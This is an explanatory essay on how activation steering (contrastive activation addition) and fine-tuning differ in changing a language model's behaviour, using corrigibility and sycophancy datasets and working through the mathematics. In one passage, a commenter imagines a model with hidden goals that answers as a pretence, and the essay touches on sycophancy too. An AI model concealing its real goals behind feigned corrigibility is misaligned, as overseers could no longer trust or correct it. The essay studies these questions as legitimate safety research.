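# Activation steering and fine-tuning: how they differ in shifting a model's behaviour

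## What steering and fine-tuning each do to a model

Activation steering and fine-tuning are two ways of changing how a trained language model behaves. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the answers they want, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that define it, until those answers become more likely. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and instead changes the activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each input, usually by adding one fixed vector to them while the model runs. Either method can make a chatbot refuse more requests or flatter its users less, and researchers can use the same set of example questions for both.

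Steering grew out of interpretability research, where researchers altered a model's activations to learn what those activations encoded. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering now belongs beside fine-tuning as a way of adapting models, and notes that direct comparisons of the two are still limited. Determining whether they do the same thing requires both mathematics and experiments.

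### How a model arrives at its next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. It keeps one vector for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier positions as well as the current one, and a feed-forward part (the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron), which uses the current position only. Both parts add their output to the vector and do not replace it:

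$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The running sum $h$ at a position is called the residual stream, a view of these models that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position, as does Llama 2 7B, the model in several of the steering experiments. Because the layers only add to the stream, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 13 stays in the sum, and all later layers compute from the altered total.

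After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the gap between their logits: $p_A / p_B = e^{z_A - z_B}$.

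Anthropic made a dataset to test corrigibility, meaning a model's willingness to let people change or correct it. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and asks whether it consents, with option (A) for yes and option (B) for no. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the unmodified model gives the token "A" a logit of 1.0 and "B" a logit of 2.4. If we ignore all other tokens, it will answer "A" about 20% of the time and "B" about 80%. A method's output shift is the change it makes to such probabilities, and in this example the developers want a shift that makes "A" more likely.

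### Contrastive activation addition

The steering method that most of the dispute concerns is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It begins by running the model twice on the slang question, once with "A" already filled in as the answer and once with "B". The two texts are a contrast pair: identical except for the final letter. At the position of that letter, and at one chosen layer $L$, the researchers record the residual stream in both runs and subtract one record from the other. They repeat this over a dataset $D$ of questions $q$, each with a desired answer $c^+$ and its opposite $c^-$, and take the mean:

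$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,\,c^+,\,c^-) \in D} \big[\, a_L(q, c^+) - a_L(q, c^-) \,\big]$$

Here $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$ at the answer letter. The subtraction removes whatever the question contributes equally to both runs. It does not remove the effect of the letter, because "A" and "B" are different tokens, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter, whatever the behaviour. Averaging removes most of this effect if the desired answer is (A) in half of the questions and (B) in the other half. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts, and Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise.

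To steer, they add the vector back at layer $L$ while the model answers a new question:

$$h_L \leftarrow h_L + m\,v$$

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the steering vector at every token position after the end of the user's prompt. In the multiple-choice tests, the model's reply opened with the words "My answer is (", and the vector was added at each of those tokens, according to a comment under a 2023 Alignment Forum post by Alex Turner, one of the method's developers. So CAA reads activations at one position and adds the vector at others. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) treats where to read and where to add as separate choices, and in its main test does both at the position just before the answer.

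The multiplier $m$ sets how strongly the vector steers the model, towards the behaviour if $m$ is positive and away from it if $m$ is negative. Panickssery and colleagues mostly used 1 and −1, with 2 and −2 in some free-form examples, and avoided larger values because they spoiled the text. They rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common size, so a multiplier of 1 does not correspond exactly to one average difference. They chose the layer by testing every layer on held-out questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter chat model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

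In the slang example, suppose adding the vector $v$ moves the logit gap from −1.4 to +1.4. The probabilities then swap, and the model answers "A" 80% of the time. The method for computing $v$ doesn't target that figure. It needs only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, and doesn't involve measuring how likely either answer was.

Steering with an average difference relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so moving an activation along that direction gives the model more of the concept. In the standard illustration, adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the word vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses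 is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models arranging the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in addition problems along a spiral.

How well a linear direction captures a concept also depends on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "yours" with 99%. Steering needs only the weak version, and only for the behaviour being steered. Even then, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a vector built from limited contrast data can pick up other factors that occur alongside the target. In questions like the one about slang, where consenting also means saying yes, one obvious candidate is general agreeableness. Turner also cautions that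 a so-called "corrigibility vector" may not produce the kind of corrigibility its makers intended.

### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning takes the same question and treats "A" as the correct continuation. It scores the model with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(A \mid q)$$

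Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights in training. At a probability of 20% the loss is about 1.61, and at 80% about 0.22. If the answer runs to several tokens, the loss adds up one such term for each. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

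The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient at the logits is $p_A - 1$ for the correct token, "A", and $p_j$ for every other token $j$. In the example, the gradient is initially −0.8 for "A" and 0.8 for "B", so the first step raises the logit of "A" and lowers that of "B". Both gradients shrink towards zero as $p_A$ approaches 1. Backpropagation uses these gradients to compute those of the weights, applying the chain rule layer by layer. For their comparison with CAA, Panickssery and colleagues made one pass over the same multiple-choice questions with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Training has converged when the loss on the data is so low that further steps barely change the model.

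Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper and very common form, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition to it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write this as

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$, the rank, is small. (The $A$ and $B$ here are matrices and have nothing to do with the answer letters.) A square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8 the two thin matrices hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. LoRA changes the layer's output by $BAh$, which varies with the activation $h$ coming in, whereas CAA adds the same $mv$ whatever the input.

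### How a change is found, and where it is applied

CAA and fine-tuning differ in how they compute a change to the model and where they apply it. CAA computes the change from differences between activations and applies it to activations, while fine-tuning computes it from gradients and applies it to weights. These two choices are independent, and researchers have built all four combinations.

| | Applied to activations | Applied to weights |
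|---|---|---|
| **Found by contrasting activations** | Contrast vector added while the model runs (CAA) | Contrast vector written permanently into a bias |
| **Found by gradient on the outputs** | Trained vector, or activation adapter | Ordinary fine-tuning, including LoRA |

A trained vector works exactly as a contrast vector does at run time and differs only in how it is obtained. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) starts one vector per layer at zero and trains it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers rather than supplying correct ones. An activation adapter computes the change from the activation itself. One example, from Adila, Cooper and colleagues' *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), is $\delta h = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are thin matrices and $\phi$ is a non-linear function.

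Writing a contrast vector into the weights means adding it to a bias, a constant that some layers add to their output regardless of the input. Turner describes CAA itself as a change to one bias term that requires no extra compute when the model runs. But a weight matrix alone cannot absorb a constant offset, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out, so the model must have a bias term or gain one. A bias also acts at every token position, including those in the user's prompt, whereas CAA in the procedure above does not change activations at the prompt's positions.

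Some methods convert weight changes into steering, or steering into weight changes. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) translates weight changes that training has already produced into steering vectors. *WAQS* (2026) folds a steering change into a layer's weight matrix and bias.

Many published comparisons of steering with fine-tuning, including the one in Panickssery and colleagues, compare a contrast vector in the activations with gradient training of the weights. These methods differ in both how the change is found and where it is made, so either or both could explain a difference in behaviour. Xu and colleagues separate the two factors more cleanly. They train a vector, a LoRA and a set of ordinary weights on the same losses, and add a mean-difference vector that requires no training. Comparing the trained vector with the LoRA tests the effect of where the change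 is made, and comparing it with the mean-difference vector tests the effect of how the change is found.

### Three strengths of "the same output shift"

Claims that one method can reproduce the other also differ in their standard of success. The weakest standard is the same score on a task. Adila and colleagues meet it with activation adapters that train 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and come within 0.2 to 0.9% of its accuracy, averaged over tasks and models. But models with the same score can give their answers very different probabilities. If a test counts only the more likely letter, a model that gives "A" a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% both get the slang question right.

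Under a stricter standard, the steered and fine-tuned models must give the same next-token probabilities, $P_{\text{steer}}$ and $P_{\text{ft}}$, on the training distribution. That is, $P_{\text{steer}}(\cdot \mid x) = P_{\text{ft}}(\cdot \mid x)$ for inputs $x$ of the kind that the training data contained. Two models could meet this standard on every two-option question about corrigibility and still respond differently when a user raises the same matter in open conversation.

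The strictest standard requires that equality to hold for every input $x$, including computer code, other languages and prompts that nobody has tried. One input on which the models differ refutes the claim that they meet this standard. No finite set of tests can establish that claim, so it has to be supported mathematically.

In 2023 Turner was confident that contrast vectors would at least add to the effect of fine-tuning and might outperform it. His reason was that the contrast between two answers remains after training has converged and has no more signal to learn from. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expected ordinary training against obvious sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to remove it. By Turner's account, Greenblatt was open to a vector adding something further, but unsure.

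## What each method takes from the same examples, and why fine-tuning's signal runs out

Turner based his argument on one question from the corrigibility dataset, in which the model must either (A) accept the replacement of its core goal with a new one that is equally helpful and equally dangerous, or (B) object. Suppose developers fine-tune the model to answer (A) until it gives "A" a probability near 1 and "B" a probability near 0. Turner claimed that "naive" fine-tuning can then extract nothing further from this question. But CAA uses the difference in activations between a run with "A" filled in and a run with "B", which is zero only if the model has "identical thoughts/activations" in both. If the runs differ in, say, whether the model intends to flatter the user, steering can still use that difference.

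Turner noted that fine-tuning could reproduce a steering vector by updating one bias term, but asked what it would find in practice. His argument is about the information in the training signal. It depends on that signal disappearing and on something useful remaining in the activations. The first condition can nearly be settled with algebra, but the second is much harder to establish.

### How the training signal shrinks

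The gradient in the slang example follows from writing the cross-entropy loss on "A" in terms of the logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_A = -z_A + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiate with respect to the logit $z_k$ of any token $k$. The term $-z_A$ contributes −1 if $k$ is "A" and 0 otherwise. The logarithm contributes $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the token's probability $p_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

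where the target $y_k$ is 1 for "A" and 0 for every other token. If only "A" and "B" have any real probability, the two gradients are equal and opposite, and the loss depends only on the logit gap $\Delta = z_A - z_B$.

| Probability of "A" | Logit gap $\Delta$ | Loss | Gradient at the logit of "A" | Gradient at the logit of "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.223 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0101 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
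| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 |

From the top row to the bottom, the gap grows less than sevenfold while the gradient shrinks by a factor of 2,000. The chain rule carries this shrinkage to every weight in the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -(1 - p_A)\, \nabla_\theta \Delta$$

The factor $1 - p_A$ is the error, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. The other factor, $\nabla_\theta \Delta$, is how sensitive the logit gap is to each weight. When $p_A$ is 0.9999, even a weight with a large influence on the gap has a gradient only one ten-thousandth the size of that influence. With a full vocabulary, the same error multiplies the expression, and a probability-weighted average of the competing logits replaces $z_B$.

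If the sensitivity stays constant, plain gradient descent widens the gap only logarithmically with the number of steps. Starting from even odds, reaching a probability of 0.9999 takes about a hundred times as many steps as reaching 0.99. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps shrink in proportion to the gradient. Adam, which is more common for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so its steps shrink more slowly than the gradient does.

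### The loss never quite reaches zero

Softmax cannot output exactly 1 for finite logits, so some error and some gradient always remain. Turner's wording is too strong on this point, and work on simpler models shows that the remaining gradient can be useful.

Data are linearly separable if some flat boundary puts every example on its correct side. Once a linear classifier has found such a boundary, doubling all its weights makes every correct answer more probable and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent then converges in direction to the boundary with the largest margin, the greatest distance to the nearest example. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the weights keep growing late in training while their direction slowly rotates towards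 that boundary.

The rotation comes from the error term. Each question's gradient is scaled by its error, so other things being equal, a question at 0.99 counts a hundred times as much as one at 0.9999, and the questions with the smallest gaps eventually determine the direction. Soudry and colleagues use this result to explain why further training can help even after a classifier gets every training example right and the loss is tiny. The same could hold for a language model that already answers (A) almost every time. Further training would barely change its answers to the training questions but might change its answers to new ones.

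But the improvement is very slow. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with steps of fixed size, the gap between the margin and its best value shrinks as $1/\log(t)$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, halving the gap means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Much larger steps, which compensate for the vanishing gradient, improve the rate for linear models with exponential loss to $\log(t)/\sqrt{t}$, and the same increase in steps then cuts the gap about 16-fold. These theorems cover linear models and some restricted cases of deeper networks, so they are only a guide for a transformer. One pass over the data, as in the comparison by Panickssery and colleagues, leaves little time for such slow improvement.

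### Other losses and other formats

In the equation for the weight gradient, the error goes to zero, but the sensitivity $\nabla_\theta \Delta$ need not shrink. If a developer trained the model to increase the logit gap directly, without the softmax, the gradient would not shrink with the error, even at a probability of 0.9999. The exhaustion Turner describes therefore comes from cross-entropy and not from the question itself. A loss based directly on the logit gap has no lower bound, so it would need a cap to keep it from driving the logits apart indefinitely. The extra training might also achieve little, because moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 changes only about one answer in 11,000.

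Changing the answer format also restores the signal. A model that is nearly certain to pick (A) may still assign a low probability to a written reply that accepts the new goal and explains why, and each token of that reply has its own error. A commenter objected to the multiple-choice format under *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, the earlier 2023 post where Turner and Greenblatt's dispute began. The commenter called it unnatural to train on answer letters when the goal is to change free text, and expected fine-tuning to do better with more natural data.

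Another proposal, from a commenter under Turner's post, is to keep the letters but change their weights. CAA weights every contrast pair equally, whereas cross-entropy weights each answer in proportion to the model's error on it. The commenter suggested weighting the answers as if each had been equally likely before training, which they thought might capture some or most of steering's advantage. If the model initially gave "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" 0.2, the commenter guessed, with little confidence, that "B" should get four times the weight of "A".

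When the model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" a probability of 0.2, training on "A" has an error of 0.2 and training on "B" has an error of 0.8. Cross-entropy therefore already favours "B" four to one, and to equalise them the developer would have to give the larger weight to "A" rather than "B". A fixed weight would also only delay the decline in the training signal, since four times an error of 0.0001 is still 0.0004. To prevent the decline, the developer would have to recompute the weight as $1/(1-p_A)$ at every step, and multiplying by that gives the gradient of the raw logit gap again.

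Greenblatt suggested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, as a possible better use of contrast pairs. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. When each answer is a single letter, its loss reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

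where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the logit gap in the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. Take the slang question, which started with a gap of −1.4, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. The size of the gradient is 0.050 at the start of training, and 0.043, 0.035 and 0.026 at the three probabilities in the table. So DPO's gradient fades as well, but between 0.8 and 0.9999 it loses about 40% of its size, while that of cross-entropy loses 99.95%. The gap would have to reach about 91 before DPO's gradient fell to a ten-thousandth of $\beta$.

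When the answers are single letters, though, DPO pushes the weights in the same direction as cross-entropy on the two options, because the loss depends on the weights only through $\Delta$. DPO keeps pushing for longer but uses no more information from the examples. With longer answers it does use more, because it also scores the later words of the rejected answer given the earlier ones, whereas supervised training on preferred answers never runs the model on the rejected answer.

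In reinforcement learning the signal can vanish. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples several answers to a question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all the answers earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the rewards contribute no gradient. With eight samples and a reward only for "A", this happens about 17% of the time when the probability of "A" is 0.8, 92% of the time at 0.99 and 99.9% at 0.9999. It also happens when none of the samples is "A", so a model that never answers "A" can't learn to this way. CAA doesn't depend on the model choosing either answer, because the researchers fill in both.

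### Before the letter and after it

Cross-entropy and CAA use the same questions, but the cross-entropy loss depends on the model's prediction just before the answer letter. CAA reads the activation one token later, at the letter itself. It could not read any earlier because these models attend only to preceding text, so the two runs of a contrast pair are identical until the letter.

The activations at the letter differ because "A" and "B" enter the residual stream as different vectors, regardless of any goals or intentions. That difference persists unless later layers happen to cancel it. Even a model with random weights would almost certainly pass Turner's test, which requires only that the activations not be identical. A non-zero difference on one question therefore doesn't show that any information about the behaviour is left.

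Turner's argument requires that the activations also reflect what the letter means in its question. Panickssery and colleagues looked for this by projecting the activations onto the two directions in which they varied most. The activations grouped by letter, but those after a desired answer also separated from those after an undesired one, starting about a third of the way through the layers. For the refusal questions in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, this separation was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

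According to Turner, this is to be expected because, at the answer letter, the model is ready to generate an explanation for the decision it has apparently just made, and Llama 2 is good at generating justifications for whichever answer it is given.

A two-dimensional example shows how averaging isolates this part. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes the letter (3 for "A", −3 for "B") and the second encodes the behaviour (1 for the desired answer, −1 for its opposite).

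| | After the desired answer | After the undesired answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question where (A) is desired | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (6, 2) |
| Question where (B) is desired | (−3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−6, 2) |
| Mean | | | (0, 2) |

The letter accounts for most of the difference in each question, but it cancels in the mean, leaving only the behaviour. If the model did not represent the behaviour at all, the mean would be (0, 0), although each difference would still have a length of 6.

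The letter part of the mean cancels only if (A) is the desired answer in half of the questions. If it were the desired answer in 60% of them, the mean would be (1.2, 2), and adding it would also make the model favour the letter "A". Even if the letters were assigned at random, the letter part would typically be about 0.6 away from zero over 100 questions. The calculation also assumes that the letter has the same effect in every question, which may not be true of a real model.

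### Whether the contrast survives training

The setup of supervised fine-tuning supports Turner here, because the answer letter is the last thing the model is trained to predict, apart perhaps from a closing bracket. The activations at the letter's position therefore contribute almost nothing to the loss. When the model is trained on "A", it also never runs with "B" filled in. Fine-tuning changes these activations only because the same weights operate at every position, and it doesn't directly train the model to remove the contrast between the two answers.

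Training to convergence also does nothing to preserve the contrast, and it may introduce a new confound. The converged model always assigns high probability to the desired answer and low probability to the undesired one. Swapping the letters between questions doesn't cancel this difference, because the desired answer is the likely one under either letter. If the model's activations reflect how unlikely a token is, a contrast vector computed from the converged model will partly encode that difference. The vector could then be large but capture little about corrigibility or sycophancy.

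The 2023 experiments did not test the argument about convergence. In the last reply under Turner's post, one of the researchers explained that they had computed the steering vectors from the model before fine-tuning and added those same vectors to the fine-tuned models. The sycophancy vector and fine-tuning together produced more sycophancy than either alone, but that result concerns what the original model's activations can add. Testing the argument would require training until the loss was nearly zero, recomputing the contrast vector in the trained model with balanced letters, and adding that vector instead.

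### Sensitivity and displacement

Even before convergence, the two methods take different information from a question. Let $h$ be the activation at the steering layer just before the answer, and define $\Delta$ as the logit of the desired letter minus that of the undesired one. The gradient of this gap,

$$g = \nabla_h \Delta$$

gives the direction in which the output is most sensitive to a change in $h$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ changes the gap by about $g \cdot \delta$, so for a given length, a vector along $g$ has the largest effect. The contrast vector $v$ measures a displacement: how far, and in which direction, the activation moves when the text contains one answer rather than the other. Nothing in its calculation takes account of how later layers will respond.

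Suppose that one coordinate of the activation differs a lot between the two answers but has little influence on the choice of letter, while another differs little but has a strong influence. With invented numbers, $v = (2, 0.5)$ and $g = (0.2, 1.5)$. Adding $v$, which has a length of about 2.06, raises the logit gap by

$$g \cdot v = 0.2 \times 2 + 1.5 \times 0.5 = 1.15$$

A vector along $g$ produces the same rise at a length of 0.76. The two vectors are about 68 degrees apart, so vectors that point in largely different directions can have the same effect on this answer.

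The mismatch has a standard statistical explanation. If two groups of activations have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear rule for telling them apart uses the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. This matches the direction of the difference of means only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in all directions. When some directions are noisier than others, a well-trained model should give the noisy ones less weight, which the difference of means does not do. Position adds to the mismatch, because $g$ describes the activation before the letter and $v$ the activation after it. Researchers who have compared trained vectors with contrast vectors have found low similarity.

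A large contrast therefore doesn't guarantee a large effect. If $v$ were at right angles to $g$, adding a little of it would leave the answer almost unchanged. But the coordinate that hardly affects the choice of letter might shape every sentence of a written explanation, and a gradient taken at the letter would give it almost no weight. This is a better argument for steering than the one from convergence, because it applies from the first step of training. It is only a possibility until someone measures free-form answers, and success on one model may not carry over to another. In 2023 Alex Turner wrote that he expected the method to work just as well on frontier models, but he has since added "I was wrong!" after that passage on his website.

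Greenblatt had raised a simpler explanation in the comments on *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that adding the vector acts like one large gradient step that raises the probability of the positive answers and lowers that of the negative ones. With two options, raising one probability necessarily lowers the other, because $p_A = 1 - p_B$. If the step were taken on a vector added to the activations, it would follow the average of $g$ over the questions. It would point the same way as the CAA vector only if $g$ and $v$ were aligned, but the effects on behaviour could still be similar, as in the numerical example.

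He also attributed the efficiency partly to the pairing itself. Suppose the topic of a question contributes a variance of 25 to some coordinate of the activation and everything else contributes 1. Subtracting two runs on the same question removes the topic and leaves a variance of 2. Subtracting two runs on unrelated questions leaves 52, so estimating the average equally well would take 26 times as many pairs. A method that used only the positive answers would lack this advantage.

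Turner cited results in reply from Liu and colleagues, who had also steered models with vectors and found that matched pairs were not crucial. Greenblatt then accepted that, in at least some cases, pairing was not the main reason for steering's efficiency. He still suspected that some form of gradient training could capture the same benefit.

### Donuts and prompting

In a comment under his own post, Turner used an analogy. A hungry person learns to turn towards the donut shop rather than the train station at one intersection. Once the person always makes that choice, rewarding it teaches nothing more. But the person still wants donuts more when close enough to the shop to smell them, and less when at the station. Subtracting the station mood from the shop mood gives a "donut vector", and adding it would make the person want donuts everywhere, even though the data came from a single intersection.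 Turner suggested that steering might likewise be good at changing a model's mood while leaving its internal routines as they are. He said that this explanation might be wrong, and that the claim about learning is probably not strictly true of the hungry person either.

The two situations in the analogy differ in location as well as appetite, just as the two runs of a contrast pair also differ in their letter. Subtracting one from the other could therefore give a vector for standing outside a shop, and adding that vector might make the person believe they had arrived. Separating appetite from location would require many intersections, with the shop sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Balancing the letters across contrast pairs serves the same purpose.

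Turner was replying to a commenter who had imagined a model with hidden goals that answers (A) as a pretence. In that case, more fine-tuning on (A) would mostly reinforce the pretence. With "B" filled in, the model might represent its real reason for objecting, and a vector built from that run might lead it to reveal the reason in conversation. The commenter then asked whether putting "B" in the prompt and letting the model continue would reveal the same thing. Turner answered that it wasn't clear to him why that would be true.

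The commenter's question has some force because CAA takes its activations from such prompted runs. Whatever the vector contains about the answer "B" was already present when the model read a prompt ending in "B". The commenter suggested a possible advantage for steering, which is that a model might recognise words someone else had written for it, and steering would avoid this by making the model produce the words itself. That could help when the vector is added, but not when it is computed, because the researchers also write the letters in the contrast pairs.

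CAA adds averaging to such a prompt, which gives researchers a vector they can apply to conversations where nobody has mentioned either answer.

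## When a change to activations can equal a change to weights

However researchers compute a steering vector, its effect on the outputs depends only on its values and on where they add it. If they add it at one layer and at every token position, fine-tuning can produce exactly the same model. The MLP in that layer ends by multiplying a vector of features $f$ by an output matrix $W_d$ and adding the result to the residual stream. Give the MLP a bias $b$ that starts at zero:

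$$h_L = h_{L-1} + \text{attention}_L + W_d f + b$$

Setting $b = mv$ gives the same $h_L$ as adding $mv$ to the stream, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. All later layers then compute the same thing in both models, so the two models' outputs agree on every input, which is the strictest of the three standards for an equal output shift. Xu and colleagues use one formula for the change at a layer, whether it comes from steering or training, $\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b$. Steering with a fixed vector changes only $b$, LoRA changes only $W$, and ordinary training can change both.

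Fine-tuning could therefore find any such vector, but the loss need not be lowest at the contrast vector.

LoRA usually leaves biases unchanged, so it has to imitate a fixed vector by changing weight matrices. A rank-one weight change has the form $\Delta W = u a^\top$ and shifts the layer's output by $u\,(a \cdot h)$. The direction $u$ is fixed, but the strength $a \cdot h$ depends on the activation $h$. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a LoRA as a set of steering directions, each with an input-dependent strength. The shift would be nearly constant if the activations had almost the same value along some direction on every input and training aligned $a$ with it. Otherwise the strength varies between tokens and can change sign. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn steering vectors into rank-one edits of individual model components,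 and the strength of those edits also depends on the input.

### Adding the vector at only some positions

CAA leaves the positions in the user's prompt unchanged, which a bias cannot do because it is added at every position. A rank-one weight change could copy CAA exactly if $a \cdot h$ were 1 at every position in the reply and 0 at every position in the prompt. A chat model probably represents whose turn it is, but that doesn't guarantee that a single linear function of the activation takes exactly those values.

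The choice of positions matters because later tokens attend to earlier ones. At each position, attention computes a query $q$, and for every position $j$ that it can attend to, a key $k_j$ and a value. The softmax of the scores $q \cdot k_j$ gives weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Suppose that steering shifts every query by $\delta q$, every key by $\delta k$ and every value by $\delta v$. The new score is

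$$(q + \delta q)\cdot(k_j + \delta k) = q \cdot k_j + \delta q \cdot k_j + (q + \delta q)\cdot \delta k$$

The last term is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax, and only the shifted query changes the attention weights. The shifted values add $\delta v$ to the average.

If researchers steer only some positions, the last term is added only to those positions' scores and no longer cancels. Suppose four tokens have equal scores, so each has a weight of 1/4, and the term is 1.1. Steering one token raises its weight to about 1/2, while steering all four leaves every weight at 1/4. A vector added only to the reply can therefore make the model attend more or less to its own earlier words than the equivalent bias would.

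This calculation leaves out the normalisation before each attention layer and the position-dependent rotation that many models apply to queries and keys. Both make the shifts differ between tokens. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that a vector in the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once, so no single term describes its effect on attention.

Steered positions also affect later parts of the conversation, because the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them. *Improving Activation Steering* reports that repeatedly reusing steered keys and values makes replies less coherent from turn to turn.

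### The oracle shift

Steering can copy any fine-tuned model if the added vector may differ for every token of every input. Adila and colleagues define the oracle shift as the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the base model's on the same input $x$:

$$\delta h_{\text{oracle}}(x) = h_{\text{FT}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Adding the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the base model's to the base model's activation gives the fine-tuned model's activation. If researchers do this after the last layer, and fine-tuning has not changed the final conversion into logits, the two models give identical outputs. After an earlier layer, the match may be imperfect because the base model's later layers still have their old weights. Adila and Cooper acknowledge in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that this procedure overwrites one model's hidden state with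 the other's.

So the oracle shift proves little more than that a suitable change to the activations exists. Computing it requires running the fine-tuned model on each new input, which already gives researchers that model's output. The same method would work with any other model of the same shape, even one with random weights.

The oracle is more informative as a target for simpler methods. Adila and Cooper found that the oracle shifts for different inputs lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. But the shift need not be a linear function of the activation. For example, if every shift were a fixed vector multiplied by $|h_1|$, all the shifts would lie on a single line, but $|h_1|$ is not a linear function of $h$. When Adila and Cooper replaced the oracle with its best linear approximation, the outputs were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as those of ReFT, a trained low-rank linear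 adapter, or farther. They measured distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical.

Weights can copy any activation shift just as easily on a single input. Suppose a weight matrix receives the vector $v$ and its output should move by $\delta$. The change

$$\Delta W = \frac{\delta\, v^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

achieves this exactly, because $v^\top v = \|v\|^2$. *Learning without training* (2025) uses this construction to reproduce the shift that extra text in a prompt causes, and shows that it is the smallest of many rank-one changes that would work. But the same $\Delta W$ acts on every other input too. If $v$ is $(3, 4)$, an input of $(6, 8)$ produces twice the intended shift and an input of $(4, -3)$ produces none. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the construction to all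 token positions, and each position needs its own weight change. The two methods come apart only when one change has to serve many tokens.

### A gated MLP to first order

For that case, Adila and colleagues compare small changes to an MLP's input with small changes to its weights. Their analysis is first-order: it keeps the terms proportional to a change and drops those that involve its square or higher powers. The MLP is a gated linear unit (GLU), the type in Llama, Gemma and Qwen:

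$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d f, \qquad f = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

The matrices $W_g$ and $W_u$ each turn the activation $h$ into a longer vector, $\phi$ is a non-linear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $\phi(W_g h)$ acts as a gate, since any entry near zero blocks the matching entry of $W_u h$. $W_d$ then maps the product back to the width of the residual stream.

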